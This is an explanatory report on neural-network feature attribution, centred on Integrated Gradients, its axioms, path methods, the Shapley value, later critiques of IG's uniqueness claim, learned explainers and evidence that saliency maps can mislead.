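# Integrated Gradients and learned explainers: two ways to attribute a neural network's prediction to its inputs

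## Attributing a prediction to its inputs

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a neural network by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For example, an attribution method might score every pixel of a photograph that the network labels "goldfinch", or every word of a film review that it labels "positive". One of the best known of the dozens of such methods is Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) derived from a short list of mathematical requirements in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. IG computes the scores directly from the network, which it has to run many times for each explanation. A learned explainer is a second network that, once trained, takes the same input and outputs the scores in a single run.

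Developers use attributions to debug networks and to find spurious cues that they rely on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. A product can also show attributions to its users, so that a doctor, for example, can check which part of a retinal scan led to a network's diagnosis.

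### The target model, its features and the baseline

A trained network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs one or more numbers. The *target model* is the trained network whose prediction someone wants to explain. A *feature* is one unit of the input that receives a score, and the person seeking the explanation chooses the unit. It might be a pixel or a square patch of an image, a column of a table, or a token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Classifiers often output one number per class, and an attribution then concerns just one of them, usually the highest.

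*IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial notebook for the open-source attribution library Captum, uses a sentiment classifier for film reviews. The classifier outputs a score between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). For the input "It was a fantastic performance !", which is six tokens including the exclamation mark, it outputs 0.96. Attributing this prediction to its inputs means working out how much of the 0.96 each token accounts for.

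Answering the question requires a point of comparison, since 0.96 is only high or low relative to the output for some other input. That other input is the *baseline*, which stands for the absence of information. The Captum notebook builds its baseline from padding tokens, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. For images, a common choice is a completely black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues defend using a baseline on the grounds that people assign blame in a similar way, by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the cause.

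Suppose the classifier outputs 0.50 for a text made only of padding. There is then 0.46 to share out among the six tokens, and an attribution might look like this (the 0.50 and the scores are illustrative; only the 0.96 comes from the notebook):

| it | was | a | fantastic | performance | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

A positive score means the token raised the output relative to the baseline, a negative score means the token lowered it, and a score near zero means the token made little difference. The six scores add up to exactly 0.46, which only some methods guarantee.

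The target model is a function $F$ that maps an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ to a number. An attribution of the prediction at $x$, relative to a baseline $x'$, is a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. This definition leaves open what "contribution" means, and nearly all the disagreement about attribution is over that. Requiring the contributions to add up to the right total doesn't settle it because, as Wang and colleagues point out, one prediction gives one equation for $n$ unknowns, so infinitely many lists fit. For example, giving the whole 0.46 to "it" would still produce the right sum. An attribution method is a rule for picking one list. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the main families of methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no such rule is free of assumptions.

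The baseline is one of those assumptions, and a poor choice can be hard to notice. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature. A blood sugar of zero would kill the patient, so a row of zeros is a strange stand-in for "no information", even though it looks neutral. The baseline could instead be the average patient, or patients drawn at random from the training data. Each choice changes the question being answered. The reasons a patient's risk is higher than the average patient's may differ from the reasons it is higher than the model's output for a row of zeros.

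A high score for blood sugar describes how the model's output depends on that column. Whether lowering a patient's blood sugar would lower the actual risk is a causal question. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions can be used to answer it only under further assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state.

### Gradients, and the forward and backward pass

Attribution is easy for a linear model. If the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \ldots$ and the baseline is all zeros, feature $i$ contributes its coefficient times its value, $w_ix_i$. A deep network has no fixed coefficient for each feature. It consists of layers, and a typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers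 unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Because a ReLU passes on changes when its input is positive but not when it is negative, the effect of a feature on the network's output depends on the values of all the input features.

The *gradient* is the nearest thing to a coefficient. It is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.001 raises the output by 0.002, the slope for that pixel is 2.

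Software computes the gradient in two steps. The *forward pass* runs the input through the layers to the output and stores the intermediate values. The *backward pass* works back from the output through the layers, multiplying slopes together by the chain rule of calculus, until it has a slope for every feature. In this report, a *model pass* is one run in either direction. The method is practical because one backward pass gives all the slopes together. According to the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), computing the full gradient often takes about four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function once. Nudging each feature separately would take one forward pass per feature, or 50,176 passes for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

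Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one feature and one ReLU to show what a gradient can miss:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Take $x = 0$ as the baseline and $x = 2$ as the input. At the baseline, the ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1, so the network outputs 0. At the input, the ReLU receives $1 - 2 = -1$ and outputs 0, so the network outputs 1. The network has only one feature, so that feature accounts for the whole increase from 0 to 1. But the backward pass multiplies by the ReLU's slope, which is 0 for a negative input, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 and gives the feature no credit. The function rises between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and is flat after that, and the gradient at $x = 2$ reflects only the flat part.

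Large networks behave like this too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, on a series of pictures that fade in from a baseline to the full photograph. The output for the correct class rises sharply while the picture is still faint and then barely changes, which is called saturation. At the full photograph, the gradient may therefore be tiny for the pixels that produced the rise. To address this, IG averages the gradients over the whole series and multiplies each feature's average by its change from the baseline.

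### Three families of methods

One family of methods, which includes IG and the plain gradient, traces gradients or a similar signal back through the target model. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) write in *Learn to Rank* that these methods are efficient and that their scores come directly from the model's own computations. They add that many of the methods work only with certain architectures, and that relying on local gradients can bias the scores toward edges and textures.

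Another family of methods perturbs the input and measures how the output changes, without using the network's internals. With the film review, one would replace "fantastic" with padding and run the classifier again. If the output fell from 0.96 to 0.61, the word would get a score of 0.35. An early version for images slides a covering window across the picture and records the output at each position. Removing one feature at a time can miss interactions between features. In "a fantastic, wonderful performance", deleting either adjective might change the output little because the other still expresses the praise. Later methods therefore hide many different combinations of features, which captures such interactions but requires many more runs. Perturbation scores have the advantage of being based on measured changes in the output. A weakness, besides the computation required, is that a review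 full of padding or a photograph full of holes may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

Gradient methods and perturbation methods are both *direct methods*, which compute each attribution afresh from the target model. The remaining family trains a second network to predict the scores. In *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021) ran IG on the training reviews of a film-review classifier built on the language model BERT. They then trained another network of similar size to reproduce the IG score of every token. For a new review, this network needed one forward pass, while IG needed 40 passes through the classifier.

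Such a network is a *learned explainer*. The literature also calls it an amortized explainer, because the computation used to train it is done once and spread over all later explanations. This training is called *explainability training*. The explainer can learn to reproduce the scores of a direct method, as it did for Schwarzenberg and colleagues, or it can learn from how the target model's output changes when the inputs are altered. Schinagl and colleagues call this family the least explored.

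IG has provable properties, including scores that add up to the change in the prediction, but it needs many model passes for every explanation. A learned explainer needs only one pass, but it must first be trained, and each different target model requires a separate training run. It also lacks IG's provable properties. Schwarzenberg and colleagues say that nothing guarantees how closely their explainer will match IG on a new input, and they don't expect it to reflect the classifier any better than the IG scores it learned from. They would use it in a search engine to hint at which words of a query mattered, but not in critical cases where an explanation must have guaranteed properties. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general point that a learned explainer picks up the overall pattern of explanations across a dataset instead of working on each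 case individually, so it may be less accurate on a single case.

Saturation usually makes the plain gradient inadequate for attribution, even though it is a direct method and needs only one forward and one backward pass.

### Judging an attribution by eye

For images, people usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture. The heatmap often doesn't look sensible, and we can't tell from the heatmap alone whether the cause is the model or the attribution method. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the IG map for a correctly classified goldfinch highlights the green background. Inception V4 may rely on foliage to recognise goldfinches, in which case the map is right and has exposed something odd about the model. It may instead rely on the bird, in which case the method has put the scores in the wrong place.

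A map can look right without showing what the network used. People can mark where a bird is in a photo, but not which evidence the network used, so there is nothing to check the map against. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map may sit neatly on the object while the model exploits the surroundings, and that a map that strays off the object may be accurate for a model that relies on context. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular methods produced maps that depended neither on the model nor on the data it had learned from. They compared this to edge detection, which needs no model but can trace a bird's outline that would look like a good explanation of almost any bird classifier.

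Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested how far this goes by training three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. In the first group's training data, a translucent watermark covered 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. The second group's data had the watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and the third group's data had no watermark. The first group learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC (the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture) was 0.92 on test pictures with the same link between watermark and class, and 0.79 on test pictures without that link.

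Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including IG, to test pictures with and without the watermark. The watermark stood out for all three groups of networks, although it should have stood out mainly for the first if the maps showed what a network had learned. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps gave to that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

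This is strong evidence against reading a bright watermark as proof that the network learned a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that the methods misreport the network. A watermark can disturb a network that had none in its training data, and apparently it did: the AUROC of those networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures carried one, so some credit to the watermark may well be deserved. The group with watermarks on half of each class is harder to excuse. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.89 with or without them, and the maps lit up all the same. (Even there, a steady AUROC doesn't prove that the individual outputs ignored the watermark.)

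Comparing several methods doesn't show which explanation is right either, because the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order). Someone who chooses between two explanations by eye is likely to pick the one that matches what they already believed about the model.

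Sundararajan and colleagues had the same difficulty with numerical tests. None of the tests they could think of separated faults in the model from faults in the attribution method or artefacts of altering the input. So they wrote down the properties that any acceptable method should have before looking at any attribution maps.

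## Choosing requirements: sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness

The literature calls such a property an axiom. An axiom constrains the attribution method, so we can check by algebra whether a method satisfies it, without a dataset or an opinion about what a good heatmap looks like. Sundararajan and colleagues started with two axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance, and found that most methods then in use violated at least one. They then added further axioms and argued that only IG satisfies them all. Later scrutiny has undermined this uniqueness argument but left the two original axioms largely intact.

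### Sensitivity

*Sensitivity* requires that $a_i \neq 0$ whenever the input and the baseline differ only in feature $x_i$ and the network's outputs for them differ. For example, if two loan applications differ only in income and the network scores them differently, then income made the difference, and an explanation that gives income a score of zero is wrong.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity. The output of the one-feature network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 2$, but the gradient at the input is 0, and multiplying it by the change in the feature still gives 0. IG satisfies sensitivity here because it uses the average slope between the baseline and the input. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

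Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two older methods for images, fail for a different reason. Both run a modified backward pass that discards negative signals at each ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues test them on this network:

$$A(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Let the baseline be $(3, 0)$ and the input $(3, 1)$. Only $x_2$ differs, and the output falls from 2 to 1. Because raising $x_2$ lowers the output, the signal passed back to it is negative, and both methods discard that signal at $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. So $x_2$ gets a score of zero, here and at every other input. On a real network, the methods could omit evidence against a prediction in the same way.

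Sensitivity is still a weak requirement. It applies only when the input and baseline differ in a single feature, and a photograph differs from a black picture in thousands of pixels. It also requires only a nonzero score, so 0.0001 would satisfy it. The axiom is useful for finding methods that miss a feature that affects the prediction, but it doesn't determine how to divide credit among several features.

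### Implementation invariance

Two networks are *functionally equivalent* if they give equal outputs for every possible input, even if they compute them differently. *Implementation invariance* requires a method to give such networks identical attributions. An attribution is supposed to assign credit for the output to the inputs, so it shouldn't depend on how the network computes that output. A network often has more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so two training runs could reach the same function with different parameters. Without implementation invariance, a method could explain the same loan decision differently depending on which run the bank kept.

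Methods that use only the network's outputs, such as LIME, satisfy implementation invariance automatically. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input. It can still break sensitivity, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, because all the nearby inputs may lie on the flat part of the function. The plain gradient also satisfies implementation invariance. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass credit back through the layers by special rules, do not.

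DeepLIFT runs the network on both the baseline and the input. For each ReLU, it replaces the slope with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. LRP divides the network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant. Both avoid the saturation problem because a large step from baseline to input can capture a change in the output even when the function is flat near the input.

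To show what goes wrong, Sundararajan and colleagues compare network $A$ with this one:

$$B(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The only difference is that the 1 has moved inside the first ReLU, and the two networks are functionally equivalent. When $x_1 \geq 1$, both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ equal $x_1 - 1$, so the networks agree. When $x_1 < 1$, the outer ReLU receives a negative number or zero in both networks, so both output 0.

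Let the baseline be $(0, 0)$, where both networks output 0, and the input $(3, 1)$, where both output 1. DeepLIFT's calculation then runs as follows:

| Step | Network $A$ | Network $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for the ReLU containing $x_1$ | $3/3 = 1$ | $2/3$ |
| Ratio for the ReLU containing $x_2$ | $1/1 = 1$ | $1/1 = 1$ |
| Input to the outer ReLU, baseline → input | $-1 \to 1$ | $0 \to 1$ |
| Ratio for the outer ReLU | $1/2$ | $1/1 = 1$ |
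| Score of $x_1$ | $3 \times 1 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$ | $3 \times \tfrac23 \times 1 = 2$ |
| Score of $x_2$ | $1 \times 1 \times (-1) \times \tfrac12 = -0.5$ | $1 \times 1 \times (-1) \times 1 = -1$ |

The scores add up to 1 in both columns, as they should, but DeepLIFT divides that 1 differently for two networks that give the same output for every input. LRP's attributions also differ. IG gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both networks. Along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$, both networks output 0 for the first half and have gradient $(1, -1)$ for the second. The average gradient is therefore $(0.5, -0.5)$, which IG multiplies by the input changes 3 and 1.

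Gradients satisfy implementation invariance because of the chain rule. Over a tiny step, each layer behaves like a linear function, so the slopes of the layers multiply to give exactly the slope of the whole network. That slope depends only on the function the network computes, whatever intermediate quantities it uses.

DeepLIFT instead computes its ratios over one large step. Each ratio is the average slope of one ReLU, and a product of averages generally differs from the average of the products. In network $B$, the ReLU containing $x_1$ is on for the last two thirds of the straight line and the outer ReLU for the last half. A small change in $x_1$ reaches the output only where both are on, which is half of the line, so the correct average for the pair is 1/2. DeepLIFT gets $2/3 \times 1 = 2/3$. Its ratio for the outer ReLU is 1 because that ReLU's input starts at 0, dips to $-1/3$ and climbs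 to 1, and the ratio uses only the endpoints. In network $A$ the inner ReLUs are on the whole way, so multiplying the separate averages gives the correct result and DeepLIFT agrees with IG.

The trouble arises only where several features meet. In a single chain of single numbers, finite differences do multiply correctly, since the intermediate difference cancels:

$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h} \times \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta g} = \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta g}$$

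(Sundararajan and colleagues print this relation with a "not equal" sign to illustrate the failure. Read literally, that is a slip, but their example with two features is sound.)

Someone who wants to know how a network works inside may have good reason to treat $A$ and $B$ differently, but implementation invariance seems right for explaining a prediction to the person it affects.

### Completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry

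*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness puts the scores in the same unit as the network's output. If a network estimates insurance premiums in dollars, a feature with a score of 40 accounts for $40 of the difference between the estimated premium and the baseline premium. Completeness is less useful when only the top label matters.

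Completeness can also hide how features work together. For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, resetting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two separate effects add up to 2. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, resetting either feature alone changes nothing, so the effects add up to 0. In both cases the output changes by 1 between the baseline and the input, and completeness requires the two attributions to add up to 1.

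Some people reject the completeness axiom for this sort of reason. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for using IG to measure how strongly one hidden layer of a network affects the next. One commenter replied that completeness was neither needed nor achievable by any sensible method, and another answered that scores without a fixed total are hardly attributions. Both positions are reasonable. Completeness suits dividing an amount into shares, but it's the wrong requirement for working out what would happen without a given feature.

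Completeness does not in general imply sensitivity, although Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as a stronger version of sensitivity. The argument is that if only one feature changed and the output changed, the scores have a non-zero sum, so that feature's score must be non-zero too. But the sum could come from a feature that didn't change. For example, a method that always gives the whole amount to the first feature satisfies completeness, but it breaks sensitivity when only the second feature differs from the baseline, because it gives that feature zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that the inference does hold for IG, because IG multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$ and so gives zero to any unchanged feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026) nevertheless repeat the inference in its general form.

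Three more axioms complete the list:

- *Dummy* (also called sensitivity(b)): if the function doesn't depend on a feature at all, that feature gets a score of zero.
- *Linearity*: if a model computes $\alpha F + \beta G$, its attributions are $\alpha$ times those for $F$ plus $\beta$ times those for $G$.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes the output, and the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

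Linearity matters most for ensembles. If a hospital averages the outputs of two risk models, the explanation of the average should be the average of the two explanations. Symmetry applies to cases such as $\mathrm{Sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$ with both features at 1 and a baseline of zeros. Nothing distinguishes the two features here, so any unequal split of the attribution would be arbitrary.

Dummy seems the least controversial of the three, but whether it is desirable depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a risk model uses blood pressure and ignores salt intake. Dummy requires a score of zero for salt, which is correct for the model. A doctor who knows that salt raises blood pressure might still want it to get some credit. Designers of methods that follow causal links between features have to decide whether to give it that credit, and they may have to give up an axiom. *Causal Integrated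 Gradients* (2026), which extends IG along such links, proves that its method satisfies all but one of the axioms and explains the exception.

### Path methods and the problem of sharing costs

Economists faced the same problem long before it arose for neural networks. Suppose two towns build a waterworks together, and the cost $F(x_1, x_2)$ depends on how much water each needs. A shared waterworks may be cheaper than two separate ones, so there is no obvious way to split the cost. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that amounts to increasing both demands from zero to their final levels in fixed proportion and, at every moment, charging each town for the extra cost that its own extra water causes.

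If one replaces the towns with features, the cost with the network's output and zero demand with the baseline, the Aumann–Shapley rule becomes IG:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $\partial F / \partial x_i$ is the slope of $F$ with respect to feature $i$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

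The demands need not grow in proportion. Town 1 could reach its full demand before town 2 starts. A *path method* fixes some route $\gamma(t)$ with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$ and adds up slope times movement for each feature along it:

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\, dt$$

The network's output can be pictured as the height of a landscape. A path method follows a route from the baseline to the input, splits each small step into a movement in each feature, and credits each feature with the climb that its movement causes. The total climb is the same for every route, which gives completeness, but its division among the features depends on the route. Every path method also satisfies dummy, because a feature that the function ignores has a slope of zero everywhere, and linearity, because slopes add up when functions are added. Implementation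 invariance holds because the formula uses only the function's slopes.

Sundararajan and colleagues' proof of completeness assumes that the network's output is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this isn't enough, using the Cantor staircase as a counterexample. This continuous function rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. In a ReLU network, the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions with this property, provided the gradient exists at almost every point of the path itself.

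That condition fails for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, because the function is not differentiable where $x_1 = x_2$ and the whole path lies on that line. IG is undefined there, but software still returns scores, and these can violate implementation invariance. The maximum can be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ or as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$. If the software takes the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero to be 0, which is the usual convention, the first version gives scores of $(0, 1)$ and the second $(1, 0)$. Exact ties should be rare in practice, though two equally bright pixels with a black baseline stay equal along the whole path.

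### What the axioms leave open

The best-known alternative to IG in this family is the Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature moves from its baseline value to its input value, averaged over every possible order of moving the features one at a time. Each order is a path along the edges of a box instead of through the middle, so the Shapley value is an average of path methods. It satisfies all the axioms above.

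Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on $F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. If $x_1$ is the number of bicycle frames and $x_2$ the number of pairs of wheels, the output is the number of complete bicycles, which rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

On the straight path, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so the output rises exactly as $x_1$ does and does not depend on $x_2$. IG therefore gives $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the frame and wheels can be added. In each order, the part added second gets all the credit, because the output does not change until both are present. The average is $(0.5, 0.5)$.

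IG credits only the scarce part, while the Shapley value credits every part the bicycle needed. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". They object instead that the Shapley value takes a lot of computation and relies on unnatural inputs that mix parts of the input with parts of the baseline. IG gives the wheels a score of zero, even though removing them takes the output from 1 to 0. This doesn't break sensitivity, which only covers inputs that differ from the baseline in one feature, because here two features differ. A zero from IG therefore doesn't show that the network would have given the same output without that feature.

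IG and the Shapley value disagree in the same way about powers. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) considers $x_1^{100}x_2$ with both features at 2 and a baseline of zeros. IG attributes 100/101 of the output to $x_1$, which supplies 100 of the product's 101 factors. The Shapley value splits the output equally, since resetting either feature to 0 makes the output 0. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive given the form of the function, though it is less naive if the aim is to measure what happens when a feature is missing.

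The axioms don't determine the baseline either. In Sarpong and Commey's example, the function is $x_1x_2$ and the input is $(1, 1)$. With baseline $(0, 0)$, IG attributes 0.5 to each variable. With baseline $(1, 0)$, it attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Here $x_1$ is 1 in both the baseline and the input, so the whole change in output comes from $x_2$.

### The claim that only Integrated Gradients qualifies

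The 2017 argument for uniqueness had two steps. First, Sundararajan and colleagues stated that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, citing Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing. Second, they stated that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They limited the claim to methods that use a single path because they knew that averages of several paths, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy the axioms. Neither step holds as stated, even with that restriction.

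Lundstrom and colleagues found the fault in the first step. Friedman's theorem is about costs. It assumes that more demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share is negative. Under those assumptions, every method that satisfies the axioms is a path method, or an average of path methods, whose paths are *monotone*, meaning that each feature moves in only one direction. Neural networks don't meet the assumptions, because increasing a feature can lower the output and scores must sometimes be negative.

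Their counterexample uses $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0)$. The output is 0 at both ends, and $x_2$ is the same at both. Now take a detour from $(0,0)$ up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$:

- On the way up, $x_2$ moves while $x_1 = 0$, so the output stays at 0 and nobody gets credit.
- On the way across, $x_1$ moves from 0 to 1 while $x_2 = 1$. The output rises by 1, and $x_1$ gets $+1$.
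- On the way down, $x_2$ moves back to 0 while $x_1 = 1$. The output falls by 1, and $x_2$ gets $-1$.

The attribution is $(1, -1)$. The detour that produced it satisfies all four axioms, since any path gives completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. But no monotone path, or average of monotone paths, can produce a negative score here. The function never falls when a feature rises, and no feature decreases along a monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, so every contribution is zero or positive. The detour therefore satisfies the axioms but isn't the kind of method the theorem allows.

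The detour is still a path, so it doesn't refute the claim if "path method" covers paths that double back. Sundararajan and colleagues' formal definition would permit such paths, although their text and diagram describe monotone ones. But Friedman's theorem deals only with monotone paths, so it doesn't support this wider version of the claim. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the wider version is true.

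The same detour shows why completeness implies sensitivity only for monotone path methods. For the function $x_1x_2 - x_1$, the output goes from 0 at the baseline to $-1$ at the input, and only $x_1$ changes. By linearity, the detour's scores are $(1, -1)$ minus $(1, 0)$, which is $(0, -1)$. They add up to $-1$, as completeness requires, but $x_1$ scores zero even though it is the only feature that changed. On a monotone path, a feature with equal values at both ends can't move, so its score is zero and the scores of the features that did change must add up to the whole change in output.

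To repair the first step, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*. It says that if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no feature may get a negative score. This seems fair, because no feature lowered the output. The detour breaks this axiom, since it gives $-1$ to a feature in a function that never decreases.

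With this addition, they proved that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. A smooth network's slopes are bounded, so adding a steep enough linear function makes the network non-decreasing. The new axiom guarantees non-negative scores for the sum, so Friedman's theorem applies. Linearity then lets them subtract the linear function's scores. They extended the theorem from smooth functions to networks with ReLUs, provided that the paths don't run along creases.

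The second step fails because symmetry applies only when two interchangeable features start at equal values and end at equal values. Lerma and Lucas proved that the two features must then move together along the path. For example, if the function is $x_1x_2$ and the path curves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the score of $x_1$ is the area under the curve and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it, so a curve that bows to one side gives unequal scores. But if the two features start or end at different values, the axiom doesn't constrain them and the path may bend. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path with a bend that shrinks to zero exactly in the cases that symmetry covers, so it preserves symmetry for every function even though it isn't IG.

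They call their path artificial and see no reason to use it instead of a straight line. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes a curved path of its own, still cites the 2017 theorem as showing that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry for every function, even though that claim had been refuted.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved several correct versions. The one closest to the original adds *affine scale invariance*, and IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. Affine scale invariance requires that changing a feature's units leaves its score the same, as when someone converts a model's temperature inputs from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match. This closes the loophole because the path must have the same shape for every input and baseline, up to stretching, so the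 path from all zeros to all ones determines the rest. On that path every feature starts at 0 and ends at 1, so symmetry always applies and all the features have to move together, which makes the path a straight line.

That version still assumes a single path. To rule out averages over paths, such as the Shapley value, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need more specific axioms. One is *proportionality*, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $F = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 3)$, the output is 64. IG gives scores of 16 and 48, which have the same 1 to 3 ratio as the features, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45, which do not. IG is the only method that satisfies proportionality, linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. The Shapley value satisfies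 all of these except proportionality.

Proportionality is clearly right for investors in a common fund, since each dollar contributes equally to the return. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it makes more sense there than in explaining a model. They propose *symmetric monotonicity* instead, which compares scores per unit of change. If the slope of one function in one feature is never greater than the slope of another function in another feature, the first feature's score per unit must not exceed the second's. This requirement is natural for someone who already thinks of importance in terms of slopes, but it will persuade few others. Another version starts from the division of powers in the $x_1^{100}x_2$ example, and so assumes much of what it is meant to prove.

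An Apollo Research post proposes a different final axiom for hidden layers, where the individual coordinates have no special meaning and can be rotated freely. If a rotation puts the activation along a single axis, that axis should get all the credit. The post sketches a proof that any path that isn't straight breaks this rule under some rotation. The proof starts from the 2017 form of Friedman's theorem, so it too needs non-decreasing positivity or something like it. The axiom also has less appeal for inputs, because a pixel or a table column means something on its own.

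IG is as good a method as it was in 2017. It still satisfies every axiom on the original list wherever the gradients along its path exist, and a straight line is the simplest path to use. But the argument that anyone who accepts a few obvious requirements must use IG no longer holds, because a large family of methods satisfies the requirements that are hard to dispute. Singling out IG takes further requirements, which are open to dispute. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists.

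### Equally accurate networks can have different attributions

Implementation invariance requires two networks to receive the same attributions only if their outputs match on every possible input, including inputs that never occur in practice. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points may be equally accurate and may agree on nearly every real case. But if they differ on any input, the requirement does not guarantee that their attributions will match.

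Suppose two features are almost always equal in the data, such as two measurements of a person's height. One network might learn $F = x_1$ and another $G = x_2$, so their predictions on this data are nearly identical. With a baseline of zeros and the input $(1, 1)$, IG gives $(1, 0)$ for $F$ and $(0, 1)$ for $G$. Both attributions are right because each describes what its own network computes, and no axiom in the list relates the two attributions.

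Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this into a theorem about ranking features by their overall importance to a model. They consider three properties that a ranking might have. It is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher importance score in that model. It is *stable* if the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce. It is *complete* if it decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that add up.)

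The theorem assumes that for any two collinear (strongly correlated) features $j$ and $k$, training can produce one model in which $j$ scores higher and another in which $k$ does. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. If the ranking is also stable, it puts $j$ first for every model, including one in which $k$ scores higher, so it isn't faithful to that model.

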